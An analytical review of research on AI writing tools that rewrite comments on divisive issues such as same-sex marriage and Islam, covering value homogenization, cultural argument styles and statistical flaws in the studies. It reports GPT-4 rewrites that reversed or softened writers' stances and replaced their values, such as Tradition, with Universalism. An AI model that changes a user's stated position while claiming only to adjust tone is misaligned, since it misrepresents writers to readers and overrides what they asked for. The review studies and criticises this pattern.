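# Language-model writing tools for divisive issues across cultures: design and governance

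## What does it mean for a writing tool to serve people who disagree?

A language-model writing tool completes, drafts or rewrites a person's text using a language model, a program that has learned to produce language from very large amounts of writing. Phone makers, messaging services and social networks build these tools into the boxes where people type. Much of the text is mundane, but people also use the tools to write comments on same-sex marriage, Islam or immigration, where a small change of wording can reverse the position the text expresses.

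*Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a writing tool that reversed an Indian participant's position. The participant's draft said that LGBTQ communities deserve respect and their rights need protection, but that legalizing same-sex marriage would upset both culture and nature. When GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the tool, rewrote the draft to make it "constructive", the new version argued for legalization. Anyone who read only that version would have thought the participant supported same-sex marriage. "AI misunderstood my comment," the participant wrote afterward. Missing information about the writer's side does not explain the reversal, because the researchers' software had sent the model the writer's country and stance along with the draft.

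### How a model arrives at its words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of the whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, *p*(*x*₁ | *c*) × *p*(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) × *p*(*x*₃ | *c*, *x*₁, *x*₂) × …, where *c* is the context (the instruction, the thread and the writer's draft) and *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, … are the tokens of the reply.

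Rewriting works the same way, although the result looks like an edit. The model takes the draft as part of its context and generates a complete new text, rather than changing individual words in the draft. The new text usually stays close to the old one because training rewarded closeness. But nothing in the procedure guarantees that the stance will stay the same, since "should" and "should not" are both possible continuations, with different probabilities.

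Those probabilities depend heavily on a second stage of training. A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a prompt in almost any manner, so developers train it further on judgments about its answers. In the classic version, people compare two answers to the same request, and a separate model learns to give each answer a score *r*, such that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Developers then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. (They now also use written principles, and other models as graders.)

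Each answer gets the same score no matter who is asking. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer the gentler of two comments, it scores about 0.85 higher. A model strongly optimized for high scores will then write the gentler comment for nearly everyone, including people who share the other 30 raters' preference.

Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2026), in *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, review research in which models lean toward progressive positions and prosocial ones, which put the welfare of others first. They connect the lean to training meant to minimize harm, since someone has to decide what counts as harm. They cite research by W. Russell Neuman and colleagues in which models, when asked about their leanings, attributed them to liberal-leaning training data and to human annotators who prized compassion and equality. This is weaker support than it appears,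 because a model's account of its own training is generated text rather than a record of what the developers did. The explanation is still plausible, but models need not lean this way. The same review mentions Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as a system that political ideology pushed to the right.

### Autocomplete, rewriting and drafting from notes

Writing help comes in three kinds. Autocomplete proposes the next words while the person is still writing. Rewriting returns a new version of a draft. Google's *How to use Magic Compose* distinguishes Smart Compose, which predicts the next few words of a message, from Magic Compose, which rewrites the whole draft in a style such as Formal, Chill or Shakespeare. Drafting from notes turns a person's description of what they want to say into a full draft. *LinkedIn Rolls Out Generative AI Tools to Write Posts* (2023) describes a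 LinkedIn test in which the user explained the intended post, in a recommended minimum of 30 words, and the tool wrote a draft for the user to review, edit and publish.

The kinds of help differ in how much the writer has written before the model contributes. A person who asks for a rewrite can compare the result with their own draft. A person who supplies notes leaves the model to fill in most of the reasons, and autocomplete suggests words while the writer may still be forming a view. Shahid and colleagues suspect that writing first makes a difference. Their participants had to write at least 20 words before asking for help, and the finished comments were no more alike than comments written without help, whereas several studies of autocomplete had found that it makes texts more alike and shifts opinions. Their own experiment had no autocomplete condition, so it did not test this explanation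 directly.

According to the 2026 paper on value homogenization, Bluesky, Messenger and LinkedIn use language models to help people rewrite messages. The evidence from the companies' own pages and recent news is more mixed.

LinkedIn was replacing its "enhance your post" tool, which did full rewriting, with proofreading that leaves the user's voice alone, according to *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *LinkedIn ditches post enhancement, launches Post Proofreader* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the replacement arrived in September for paying Premium members. It marks each suggested change in the text, and the member chooses whether to apply it. LinkedIn was worried about the number of generic posts and does not seem to have considered whether rewriting distorted users' opinions.

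On Bluesky, the rewriting comes from a third-party add-on called CLR:SKY. Its maker, a fellow at a Harvard research center, describes three functions in the Berkman Klein Center's *ASML Fellow Launches CLR:SKY* (2025): a "weather report" whose icons turn from sunny to stormy as a draft becomes more toxic, an editor that offers gentler rewrites, and an assistant that suggests how to acknowledge the other side's view.

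The Messenger claim, which goes back to a 2024 promotional video from Meta, is the hardest to confirm. Meta's *Commands on Messenger* lists commands for asking its assistant a question or making an image but none for rewriting, though such a list might not include a rewrite button. WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, does offer rewriting. *Get the Tone of Your Message Right with Private Writing Help* (2025) announced the feature with styles such as professional, funny or supportive, off by default and in English first. Microsoft offers a similar function in personal accounts on Teams, its chat service, where users can adjust a message's tone and length.

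All these menus are about manner. WhatsApp presents its tool as being for people who know what they want to say and need help with how to say it. That distinction works well enough for a message about dinner, but it can fail on a divisive issue, as it did when the Indian participant asked for a better manner and got a different opinion. *Writing Assistants Should Model Social Factors of Language* (Kulkarni and Raheja, 2023), a position paper without an experiment by two researchers at the writing-software company Grammarly, criticizes such tools for treating language as information and neglecting its social side. Its list of neglected factors includes age, personality, social norms and the purpose of the text, but not the writer's convictions as a separate factor.

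### Stances, values and cultures

A divisive issue is a public question on which people disagree at least partly because they rank values differently. Two people can agree on everything that would happen if India legalized same-sex marriage and still disagree about whether it should. A stance is the position a text takes on such an issue, which can be for, against, or a qualified view in between. Surveys and software tend to record stances as "against", "neutral" or "support", but none of these labels fits the Indian participant's view well, because the participant supports LGBTQ rights but objects to same-sex marriage.

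A value is a belief about what is worth pursuing or how to behave. Values supply reasons for a stance but do not determine it. When Shahid and colleagues asked people to comment on a thread hostile to Islam, Muslim participants appealed to Tradition more than other religious groups did, defending their faith by pointing to its peaceful teachings. On the same-sex marriage thread, appeals to Tradition came mostly from opponents. A tool that plays down Tradition therefore hurts more than one political camp.

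The capitalized value names come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose scheme of ten basic values researchers apply to language models most often. He arranged the values in a circle, and the table follows that order, so its last row leads back to its first.

| Value | What it prizes | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and choice | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
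| Hedonism | Pleasure | Shared by Openness to change and Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status and control | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety, social order, stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Keeping to rules and expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Commitment to one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of others, above all those close by | Self-transcendence |
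| Universalism | Equality, tolerance and justice for everyone | Self-transcendence |

Values near each other on the circle are easy to pursue together, while those on opposite sides conflict. Conservation, which here means preserving the existing social order, is opposite Openness to change. Self-enhancement, the pursuit of one's own interest, is opposite Self-transcendence, which is care for others.

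The participant's draft in the opening case can plausibly be read as expressing Universalism in its call to protect people's rights and Tradition in its worry about culture. Schwartz's scheme places these values in neighboring groups, not opposed ones, and plenty of people hold both. On that scheme, the draft was not confused, and a good editor had no need to resolve it in favor of one value. A rewrite that keeps only Universalism drops half of what the writer said.

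Culture means the norms, beliefs and habits of expression that members of a group learn from one another. Experimenters usually record the country a person lives in instead, because that is easier, and use India to represent collectivist cultures (which stress obligations to the group) and the United States to represent individualist ones. Country is a crude substitute for culture. Among the Indians who wrote comments for the 2026 paper, 44% opposed same-sex marriage, 27% supported it and 29% took neither side, so a tool that inferred opposition from an Indian address would have misjudged more than half of them. The participants came from an online crowdwork site and do not represent India, so the exact shares mean little, but a country with a billion adults is unlikely to be more uniform than a small sample of its crowdworkers. Among the American participants, only 10% opposed same-sex marriage,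 and a tool tuned to the country's usual view would overlook them.

### Who is affected, and what to judge

The writer has the most obvious stake, since the text goes out under the writer's name. Readers have a stake too, because they take the text as evidence of what the writer thinks and rarely see the draft. So do the people the text is about, such as gay couples, Muslims, or the writer's opponents in the thread. Practitioners of value-sensitive design, a method of designing for the values of everyone a technology affects, call readers and the people written about indirect stakeholders, because the tool affects them even though they don't use it. The platform has its own interest in calm threads and active users, and it decides which kind of help appears and whether that help is on by default.

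A test of the model alone can therefore miss a good deal. An evaluation should cover the whole socio-technical system, meaning the model together with the interface, the platform and its rules, and the people who use the tool or feel its effects. In the case of CLR:SKY, the add-on's team wrote the interface, Bluesky carries the posts, and the software that rates a draft's tone comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. In early May, CLR:SKY (2025) thanked users for pointing out that the tone classifier was reinforcing racial and social bias, and said it would pass their screenshots on to Jigsaw. Testing only the rewriting model would have missed this bias, because it was in the classifier that decides whose drafts get a storm cloud.

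People's expectations of the system also shape its effects. One participant in the 2025 experiments accepted a "neutral" rewrite of a comment on an anti-Muslim thread because they suspected that being Muslim made their own view "too biased to meet the appropriate criteria". The model's sentence may have been harmless, and any harm came from a member of a minority deferring to what looked like an official standard. Shahid and colleagues cite a related argument by Jonas Carstens and Dennis Friess that such tools need to be judged within existing social hierarchies, because the style of argument they encourage favors people whose education trained them in it.

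### Three tests

"Serving people who disagree" is vague enough that almost any tool could claim to do it. Three tests make it checkable.

A tool passes the test of fidelity when the text it returns keeps the writer's stance, including its qualifications, and the values the writer gave as reasons. It clearly fails if it reverses the stance. It also fails if it keeps the conclusion but changes the reasons, for instance by turning an objection based on religious tradition into one about administrative cost, because the writer then appears to be a different sort of opponent. A writer who asks for a politer comment has agreed only to a change of tone.

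A writing tool provides equal service if it works equally well for people of different cultures and convictions. An average can hide differences between groups. If 90 writers in 100 hold a view that the tool expresses perfectly and the other 10 hold one that it always distorts, its overall fidelity is 90%, but its fidelity for the second group is zero. Equal service also depends on access, since a feature that works only in English does not help someone who argues in Tamil.

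The third test is fairness to the people written about. A text can oppose what a group wants, or criticize what it believes, and still pass. It fails if it demeans the group's members or blames all of them for what some have done. Even a well-intentioned text can fail. In the 2025 study, the researchers had GPT-4 write a comment against Islamophobia, and the result referred in passing to Islam's "damaging treatment" of women, LGBTQ people and non-Muslims.

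Politeness is deliberately left off the list. The rewrite in the opening case may well have been more polite than the draft, but it still failed the writer.

The tests can conflict. One participant in the same experiments typed their own instruction instead of using the ready-made options: "Make them sound dumb for being so bigoted." A tool that complies is faithful to that writer but unfair to the people the comment is about. If it instead writes something kinder without saying so, it is fairer to those people but unfaithful to the writer, who may not notice the change.

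## Can language models help people in different cultures disagree constructively?

In one experiment, the main measure was how constructive readers found people's comments. Readers in India and the United States mostly found comments more constructive when people had written them with GPT-4's help, and 82% of the people who had this help were satisfied with what they submitted. The same experiment produced the rewrite that changed a comment opposing same-sex marriage into one supporting it.

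Shahid and colleagues start from a common definition of a constructive comment as one that balances argument with politeness. Their study had two phases and about 600 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). In the first phase, readers chose between two styles of argument. In the second, people wrote comments with or without help from a language model, and other readers compared them. All the comments responded to real Reddit threads in English, with two homophobic and two Islamophobic threads for each country. One was titled "Islamic Takeover of India by 2047".

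### Logical and dialectical argument

As psychologists use the terms here, people who argue logically take a side and defend it step by step, with evidence for each claim. They assume that when two positions contradict each other, at least one is wrong. People who argue dialectically assume that each position holds in some contexts but not others, so they bring in the opposing view and look for a middle ground. A supporter of same-sex marriage arguing logically might write that marriage carries inheritance rights, that couples who cannot marry lose those rights, and that the law should therefore change. The same person arguing dialectically might grant that tradition holds families together and ask how the law could respect both tradition and the couple.

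Psychologists such as Kaiping Peng, Richard Nisbett and Ara Norenzayan linked these styles to culture. In their research, Americans and Europeans facing a conflict of views tended to work out which side was right, while people in collectivist cultures were more willing to accept the contradiction and seek a balance. The styles also have a social explanation. Studies in India and China found that people often take a face-to-face argument personally and consider it uncivil, and where deference to rank is strong, open dissent is risky. An indirect, moderate reply lets a person disagree without damaging the relationship.

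Americans were predicted to prefer logical online comments, and Indians dialectical ones. If the prediction held, a writing tool could choose a style based on the user's country.

To test it, Shahid and colleagues had GPT-4 write logical and dialectical comments, for and against, of up to 100 words each. They told it to use formal logic, evidence and an assertive tone in the logical comments, and to be indirect and seek a middle ground in the dialectical ones. Crowd workers then labeled the style of each comment, and a comment qualified only if at least 60% of its labels matched the intended style. Only 71 of the 123 comments checked met that standard. This suggests that people often could not tell the styles apart in short comments, and the experiment used the comments where the difference was clearest.

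### What readers preferred

Each reader saw pairs of comments, one in each style, written for the same thread and from the same assigned stance, and picked the more constructive one. Readers picked the dialectical comment in 68% of 396 pairs, with Americans choosing it 73% of the time and Indians 65%. Peng's earlier work had suggested about 40% for Americans, so the prediction clearly failed for them. The eight-point gap between the countries is the opposite of what was predicted, but with about 50 readers in each country, it is too small to show that Americans like the dialectical style more than Indians do.

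Given the same task, GPT-4 picked the dialectical comment in 84% of its pairs, compared with 68% for people, or about a quarter more often. The paper describes the model as 2.46 times more likely than people to do so, but that figure is a ratio of odds (84 to 16 against 68 to 32). GPT-4 was also judging text that it had written.

Human readers and GPT-4 tended to give different reasons. People most often chose the presence of solutions (23% of all reasons given) and the use of logic and facts (21%), while GPT-4 most often chose balance between viewpoints (25%) and politeness (24%). People's answers were spread almost evenly over the five options, so this is a difference of emphasis. Still, a tool that used GPT-4 to grade comments for constructiveness would reward balance and politeness more than human readers do.

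In the published examples, the instruction to take a middle ground seems to have changed the dialectical comments' stance as well as their style. One pair of comments was supposed to come from an Indian who is critical of Islam. In the logical version, the writer blames an extremist interpretation of the religion and wants Islamic society to reform. In the dialectical version, the writer points out that many Muslims are as native to India as anyone else, and asks people to oppose extremism instead of Muslims. An American dialectical comment that was supposed to support same-sex marriage never does. Some readers may therefore have chosen the dialectical comments for their milder opinions rather than for their way of arguing.

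### Draft first, then ask for help

For the writing phase, 103 new participants each commented on one homophobic and one Islamophobic thread, in at least 50 words. A control group wrote alone. The others wrote a draft and then had to ask GPT-4 for help at least once. They could tick one or more ready-made requests:

- make the comment relevant to the conversation
- argue step by step with logic and facts
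- present solutions
- balance contrasting views and take a middle ground
- use a polite and respectful tone

Writers could also type their own request. They could then accept, edit or reject the rewrite, or have the model generate another, and could repeat the process before submitting.

Relevance, logic and politeness each made up 23% of the requests. The middle ground made up only 12%, with little difference between Indians (10%) and Americans (14%). Readers in the first phase had liked moderation in other people's comments, but writers seldom asked for it in their own. This is not very surprising, since people who answer a hostile thread usually want to make a point. A tool that steers everyone towards the middle ground because readers like it therefore gives most writers something they did not request.

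Writers accepted the model's suggestion in 62% of cases, rejected it in 13%, regenerated it in 11% and edited it in 9%. Those who accepted often said the new version put their main points clearly. One American liked that it removed "my own potential bias". Others complained of "HR-sounding language" or an essay-like tone. An Indian participant had called Muslims "hardcore" compared with followers of other religions, and objected when the model changed this to "deep-seated religious commitment", which gave the remark a positive spin.

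The researchers checked the texts by hand and found 12 in which the model had changed the opinion the writer had expressed. The paper reports this as 12.7% but does not give the total number of texts, which would be about 95. The changes were especially common when the writer's view fell between support and opposition. This is a high rate for a tool whose users mostly asked for relevance, logic or politeness.

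Writers who used the model took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 6.7 minutes for those who didn't. Fewer of them found the task difficult (16% compared with 31%), but this difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the small differences in satisfaction and sense of ownership. Among people who used the model, Indians reported more satisfaction and ownership than Americans. Shahid and colleagues suggest that the help is more useful to people who are less confident in English.

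### How large is the advantage?

Another 157 readers compared pairs of comments from the control group, the writers who had help, and GPT-4 working alone in the first phase. Both comments in a pair answered the same thread from the same stance. The plain odds in the table come from the number of pairs each source won.

| Comparison | Pairs judged | Winner's share | Plain odds | Published odds ratio |
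|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone against human | 141 | GPT-4, 74% | 2.9 to 1 | 8.51 |
| Co-written against human | 401 | Co-written, 64% | 1.8 to 1 | 3.19 |
| GPT-4 alone against co-written | 185 | GPT-4, 55% | 1.2 to 1 | None (difference not significant) |

For its first result, the paper reports that readers were "8.51 times more likely" to choose the model's comment. That can't be right if the comment won 74% of the time, which is odds of a little under 3 to 1. The analysis counted each pair twice, once as a win or loss for the model's comment and once as the opposite result for the human comment, so 141 pairs became a sample of 282. If the model's comments won 105 pairs and lost 36, the odds are 105/36, or 2.9. The doubled data instead give an odds ratio of (105 × 105)/(36 × 36), or 8.51, which is the square of the correct odds. For co-written comments, 257 wins and 144 losses give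 odds of 1.8, and double counting turns this into 3.19. These counts also reproduce the paper's published test statistics.

The preference remains after the correction, since a split of 105 to 36 would rarely occur by chance. But the benefit of co-writing is much smaller than the headline number. In more than a third of pairs, readers thought the person who wrote alone did better.

### What the model changed in the text

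Besides asking readers, the researchers looked for linguistic markers of constructiveness, which earlier studies had found more often in comments that annotators called constructive. These markers were greater length, polite phrases, names of people and places, and signs of reasoning such as "therefore", "undoubtedly", "should" and "I think that".

Rewriting lengthened the average comment from 49 words to 73 and raised its politeness score from 9.9 to 12.4. Its tone became more positive, rising from 0.12 to 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1, and its toxicity score fell from 0.18 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

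However, these comparisons are with drafts whose writers knew that help was coming. People in the control group, who had to finish their comments themselves, wrote about 70 words and scored above 15 for politeness. The co-written comments scored significantly higher than theirs only on readability. Much of the apparent improvement in length and politeness came from the model completing unfinished drafts.

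The readability score needs some care as well. The researchers used the SMOG index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

SMOG = 3.13 + 1.04 × √(30 × words of three or more syllables / sentences)

A higher score means a harder text. Rewriting raised the average score from 5.9 to 14.8, or roughly from sixth grade to college. Shahid and colleagues treat the rise as a sign of better wording and sentence structure. It may have impressed the readers who compared the comments, but it is also consistent with the complaints about essay-like prose. Harder English also has drawbacks as well as benefits in a thread where many people speak it as a second language.

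Among writers who took the same stance on the same thread, using the model made no significant difference to how similar their comments were. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity in wording was 0.30 with the model and 0.33 without it, and average similarity in meaning was 0.42 with the model and 0.41 without it. The co-written comments used a slightly more varied vocabulary. These measures do not cover the values people appeal to, which the 2026 paper on value homogenization examined.

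Indian and American writers did not differ significantly on the markers. The researchers take this as a hint that people in both countries share an idea of what makes a comment constructive. The evidence is weak because the markers come mostly from studies of Western news sites, and the Indians and Americans were answering different threads.

### Earlier work on rephrasing

In an experiment with 1,574 participants, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, paired Americans who disagreed about gun laws and had them chat online. In some chats, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. At every other turn, the assistant held back that person's message and offered three rephrasings. One restated the partner's point, another affirmed that the partner's view was legitimate, and a third was simply more polite. The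 person could send any of these, edit them, or send the original.

People accepted two-thirds of the suggestions, about the same rate as in the later study. The clearest benefit was to their partners, who never saw the assistant. Partners who received at least one rephrased message rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected. They also scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, the willingness to let political opponents argue their case as one would wish to argue one's own. That gain was about 6 points when the chat ran its full length. People who had the assistant showed a similar gain in reciprocity but did not clearly have a better conversation. Neither group changed its mind about guns more than people in ordinary chats did. When the researchers followed up nearly three months later, the effects were gone.

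Argyle and colleagues sorted the messages into topics before and after rephrasing, and found that the topics hardly changed. But a message in favor of background checks and a message against them belong to the same topic, so this check would have missed a reversed stance. The choice screen was a better safeguard because writers could keep their own words instead of choosing an alternative.

*Promoting Constructive Deliberation* (Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan, 2024) examined which wording makes a disagreement easier to listen to. It focused on receptiveness, meaning signs that a writer is willing to engage with the other person's view while still disagreeing. It used six ways of showing receptiveness from earlier social science: hedging a claim, asking the other person to elaborate, pointing to common ground, acknowledging the other view, stating partial agreement, and expressing thanks.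 GPT-4 rewrote about 2,000 short Reddit replies in each of these ways. American crowd workers then compared the rewrites of 75 sampled replies with the originals, on a scale from −3 (the original is much more receptive) to +3 (the rewrite is much more receptive).

All six methods worked, with averages between 1.54 and 1.71, and the gains were larger for the more toxic replies. They also beat a plain instruction to be receptive. In an automatic check, the plain instruction produced a rewrite that contradicted the original in 5% of cases, against less than 3% for each of the specific methods. This result is useful for people building such tools, because an instruction like "acknowledge the other person's point" is more specific about what to change than "make this constructive".

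Even so, some of the six methods can add opinions the writer never expressed. The model's most frequent additions included "I agree that" and "I also believe". A writer who agrees with nothing in the other comment would then appear to concede something. The automatic check could not catch this because it tested for contradictions, not additions. Kambhatla and colleagues acknowledge that the most receptive rewrite may not keep the meaning as well as a subtler one would.

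Their work also shows how unsettled the target is. They count hedging as a virtue because it softens disagreement. In the studies from which Shahid and colleagues drew their markers, constructive comments hedge less. A tool could add "perhaps" to a sentence and make it more constructive by one standard and less by the other. (Whether civility is the right standard at all is a further dispute.)

### Do the conversations change?

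A survey can show which comment readers prefer, but not whether they would reply to it or stay in the thread because of it. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, came closer to measuring such behavior. They had 711 Americans discuss a controversial topic in small groups for four three-minute rounds and let them change groups after each round. Without AI assistance, participants remained about as sorted by opinion as at the start, or became slightly more so.

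In some sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested messages to users. In one version, the model was given only the user's stance and told to argue it firmly, "even if it is divisive". These suggestions did not significantly change how much people sorted by opinion overall, although the groups moved further apart in opinion. In the other version, the model was also given the stances of the rest of the group and told to acknowledge their points and look for common ground, while staying consistent with the user's view. With these suggestions, the correlation between a person's stance and those of their groupmates fell by an average of 0.135 on a scale from −1 to 1. People rarely changed their opinions, so the drop came from changes in who chose to talk to whom.

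Displaying the same advice without suggested messages had no detectable effect on sorting. This result is less secure than the rest because Huq and colleagues ran the comparison in a separate experiment the following year. They also found that people sent 96% of the suggestions they used without editing them. This is understandable given the three-minute limit, but it means that the friendlier conversation was partly an exchange of messages written by the model.

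The result complicates judging a tool by its fidelity to the writer's view. The suggestions that brought people together took account of the readers, and a tool designed only to express the writer's view would not have produced them. But the experiment compared these suggestions with those of a model instructed to be firm. It did not include a tool that faithfully kept the writer's doubts and concessions, which might do better than the firm model.

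Field evidence is less encouraging. For *Taming toxic talk* (2026), an experiment with 893 participants, researchers worked with seven large Reddit communities and invited people who had recently posted toxic comments to talk with a chatbot. Many engaged in good faith and some expressed remorse, but their toxic behavior over the next month did not differ significantly from that of a control group. *The AI Referee* (Kernell and Noh, 2026) analyzed 39 million comments on Naver News, Korea's largest online news source, and found that the uncivil share fell significantly after the site began flagging incivility automatically. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, and a flag leaves the writer to reword the comment. Neither study tested a tool that rewrites what a person is about to post.

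The evidence on rewriting across cultures still comes largely from the experiment by Shahid and colleagues, which covers a narrow range of the ways people argue. The participants were crowd workers who had said they were comfortable with sensitive content, and the Indians in the writing phase were 73% male, with an average age of 29. Everyone wrote in English. The comments averaged 70 to 80 words, which may be too short for a full logical argument, so the difference between Indians and Americans that the experiment did not find might appear in longer texts. The paper has no comparable results for people who argue in Hindi or Tamil, or with relatives in a family group chat instead of strangers on Reddit.

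## What happens to a writer's values, stance and style when a model rewrites the text?

For their 2026 paper, Shahid and colleagues labeled the values in people's comments before and after GPT-4 rewrote them. Rewriting halved the share of appeals to Tradition and raised the share of appeals to Universalism from 30% to 43%. Values changed most in comments by people who opposed same-sex marriage. The researchers call this pattern value homogenization, because many writers' texts drift towards the same few values. This can happen even when the texts share few phrases.

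### Labeling the values

The experiment involved 465 people from India and the United States. In the first phase, 234 of them each commented on one Reddit thread, either "Those who oppose same-sex marriage, why?" or "Why do people dislike Islam?" The researchers asked about half to write constructively. This made no measurable difference to how constructive the comments were, so the researchers analyzed all 234 together.

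GPT-4 then rewrote every comment using the same prompt, which described constructive comments as "respectful, fact-based, balanced, and thoughtful". The prompt also named the writer's country and stance, for example an Indian participant who opposes same-sex marriage. So that the results would not depend on this one prompt, the researchers had another 51 people write 102 comments on other threads and choose their own instructions for the rewrite. In total, the study had 336 pairs of human and rewritten comments.

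GPT-4 also did the first round of labeling. It divided each comment into segments and matched them to Schwartz's values. Two authors then checked and corrected all the labels, which averaged five per comment.

Before the model rewrote their comments, the values people expressed were more closely tied to their stance than to their nationality. On the same-sex marriage thread, Tradition made up 32% of the value labels in opponents' comments and 9% in supporters'. It also made up 23% of the labels in Indians' comments and 9% in Americans', but Indians were more likely to oppose same-sex marriage, and country no longer had a significant effect once the researchers controlled for stance.

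### How far the values moved

The table shows each value's percentage of all labels. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the five values for which the paper reports significant changes.

| Value | All writers, before | All writers, after | Opponents of same-sex marriage, before | Opponents of same-sex marriage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 10.0 | 5.0 | 29.9 | 9.4 |
| Conformity | 6.3 | 2.4 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
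| Security | 18.2 | 10.6 | 14.4 | 3.1 |
| Benevolence | 12.1 | 21.2 | 8.0 | 22.7 |
| Universalism | 29.6 | 42.7 | 16.9 | 44.5 |
| All other values | 23.7 | 18.1 | 18.4 | 17.2 |

A single number can summarize how much the mix changed. If *p* is a value's share before rewriting and *q* its share afterwards, the distance between the two mixes is

*D* = ½ × the sum of |*p* − *q*| over all values

The formula halves the sum because every point one value loses is a point another gains, so the sum counts each movement twice. For all writers, *D* = ½ × (5.0 + 4.0 + 7.6 + 9.2 + 13.1 + 5.7), or about 22. For opponents of same-sex marriage, *D* = ½ × (20.5 + 9.3 + 11.3 + 14.7 + 27.6 + 1.2), or about 42. At least 42 of every 100 appeals to a value in the opponents' comments would therefore have to become appeals to a different value to produce the mix in the rewrites. Both figures are minimums because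 changes among the "other" values, or changes in opposite directions in different comments, can cancel out.

Comments by critics of Islam changed in a similar way. Security, which in these comments mostly meant fear of terrorism and extremism, fell from 38% of labels to 18%, while Universalism rose from 23% to 44%. But in comments by supporters of same-sex marriage, the only significant change was a rise in Benevolence from 10% to 19%, and comments by supporters of Islam showed no significant change.

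The paper's group averages converge after rewriting, though it does not measure how similar individual writers' values became. Before rewriting, opponents of same-sex marriage appealed to Universalism six percentage points less than critics of Islam did. Afterwards the gap was less than one point. Indians began five points below Americans and ended two points above them. Every group with a significant rise in Universalism started between 17% and 32% and ended between 42% and 45%.

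### When the stance changes too

One Indian participant argued that marriage is meant for having children, that gay marriage goes against nature, and that legalizing it would harm India's heritage and culture. In GPT-4's version, marriage is "not exclusively meant for procreation", many heterosexual couples have no children either, and legalization "wouldn't necessarily impact India's culture or heritage". The rewrite rebuts the writer's reasons and reads like an opponent's reply.

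The researchers looked at cases like this, in which rewriting had changed the values in comments by opponents of same-sex marriage and critics of Islam. In 91% of them, the stance had also changed, becoming neutral or supportive. The figure leaves out comments by supporters and neutral participants, and any opponents' comments whose values survived, so it isn't the rate for all comments.

The paper gives no count of cases, but its label totals allow a rough estimate. The comments by opponents and critics, together with their rewrites, have 1,067 labels. An average pair has about ten, so these writers account for roughly 107 of the 336 pairs. If GPT-4 changed the values in all of them, 91% of them would be about 97 comments, or 29% of all the rewrites. The true share could be lower. In the 2025 study, the model changed the writer's opinion in 12.7% of texts, but the writers in that study chose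 what to ask for. The researchers judged the changes in stance themselves and, unlike for the value labels, reported no figure for how often two people agreed.

As in the 2025 study, the shift happened even though the prompt always named the writer's country and stance. Telling a model where the user comes from is known as cultural prompting. But the prompt mentioned the stance only as a fact about the writer and never told the model to keep it.

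### Which version readers preferred

In the last phase, 180 new participants compared human comments with GPT-4's rewrites and chose the version closer to their own values, without knowing how either was produced. Each participant saw comments by people from their own country who shared their stance. For example, an American opponent of same-sex marriage compared another American opponent's comment with GPT-4's rewrite of it. The table shows how often participants chose the rewrite.

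| Issue and country | Opponents or critics | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage, United States | 43% | 68% |
| Same-sex marriage, India | 48% | 68% |
| Islam, United States | 47% | 75% |
| Islam, India | No significant preference | 68% |

According to the paper's summary, opponents preferred the human comments and supporters preferred the rewrites. The evidence is stronger for the supporters' preference, although it was not statistically significant among Indian supporters. Opponents were close to evenly split and did not share other readers' preference for the rewrites, which won about 60% of all comparisons.

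The near-even split is also hard to reconcile with the 91% figure. If the rewrites of opponents' comments had usually reversed the stance, readers who shared the original stance should have rejected them by a wide margin. Perhaps many rewrites only softened firm opposition into something noncommittal that an opponent could still accept. Such a rewrite may well suit a reader like one Indian critic of Islam, who wrote that Muslims "have been connected to a lot of negative behaviors" but that it was wrong to stereotype them. Some readers may also have cared more about good wording. When asked about their choices, 12% cited the language and 84% cited their values.

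The paper describes four comparisons for each of 180 readers, which would make 720, but reports 1,122 without explaining the difference. The statistical tests also treat each choice as independent, though several came from the same person, so the smaller gaps in the table deserve little weight.

### Could the prompt or the labeling explain the shift?

The prompt asked for "balanced" comments that promote understanding instead of conflict, which can explain why the model moved opponents' comments towards the middle. But the same request should have led it to add some appeals to Tradition, and a neutral tone, to equally firm comments in favor of same-sex marriage. According to the paper, supporters' comments underwent no such changes in stance, so the request does not explain the difference between the two groups.

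The drafts themselves might account for some of the asymmetry. The prompt also asked for respect and facts, and a comment that attacks a group is harder to make respectful without changing what it says. One participant claimed that the government was promoting "homosexual marriage" as part of a plan to reduce the population. A fact-based rewrite could hardly repeat this conspiracy theory, but GPT-4 could have dropped it and kept the opposition to same-sex marriage. Instead, it wrote that "many believe" same-sex marriage can strengthen the love and commitment that all couples share. The researchers did not compare equally civil drafts from supporters and opponents, which would have shown how much of the shift came from tone.

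People chose their own instructions for some comments so that the study could test the effect of the prompt. These comments are weaker evidence than they could have been, because the ready-made options came from the same descriptions of constructiveness as the fixed prompt, and the paper combines the results with those from the fixed prompt.

GPT-4's part in the labeling is another weakness, because it might find Universalism more readily in its own prose than in a participant's. The two authors who checked the labels agreed closely (a score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), but both started from GPT-4's suggestions, which tends to increase agreement. The labels also don't separate support for a value from rejection of it, so a segment counted as Universalism whether it called for tolerance or showed a lack of it. If some of the opponents' 17% was remarks against tolerance, what their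 comments advocated changed more than the table implies.

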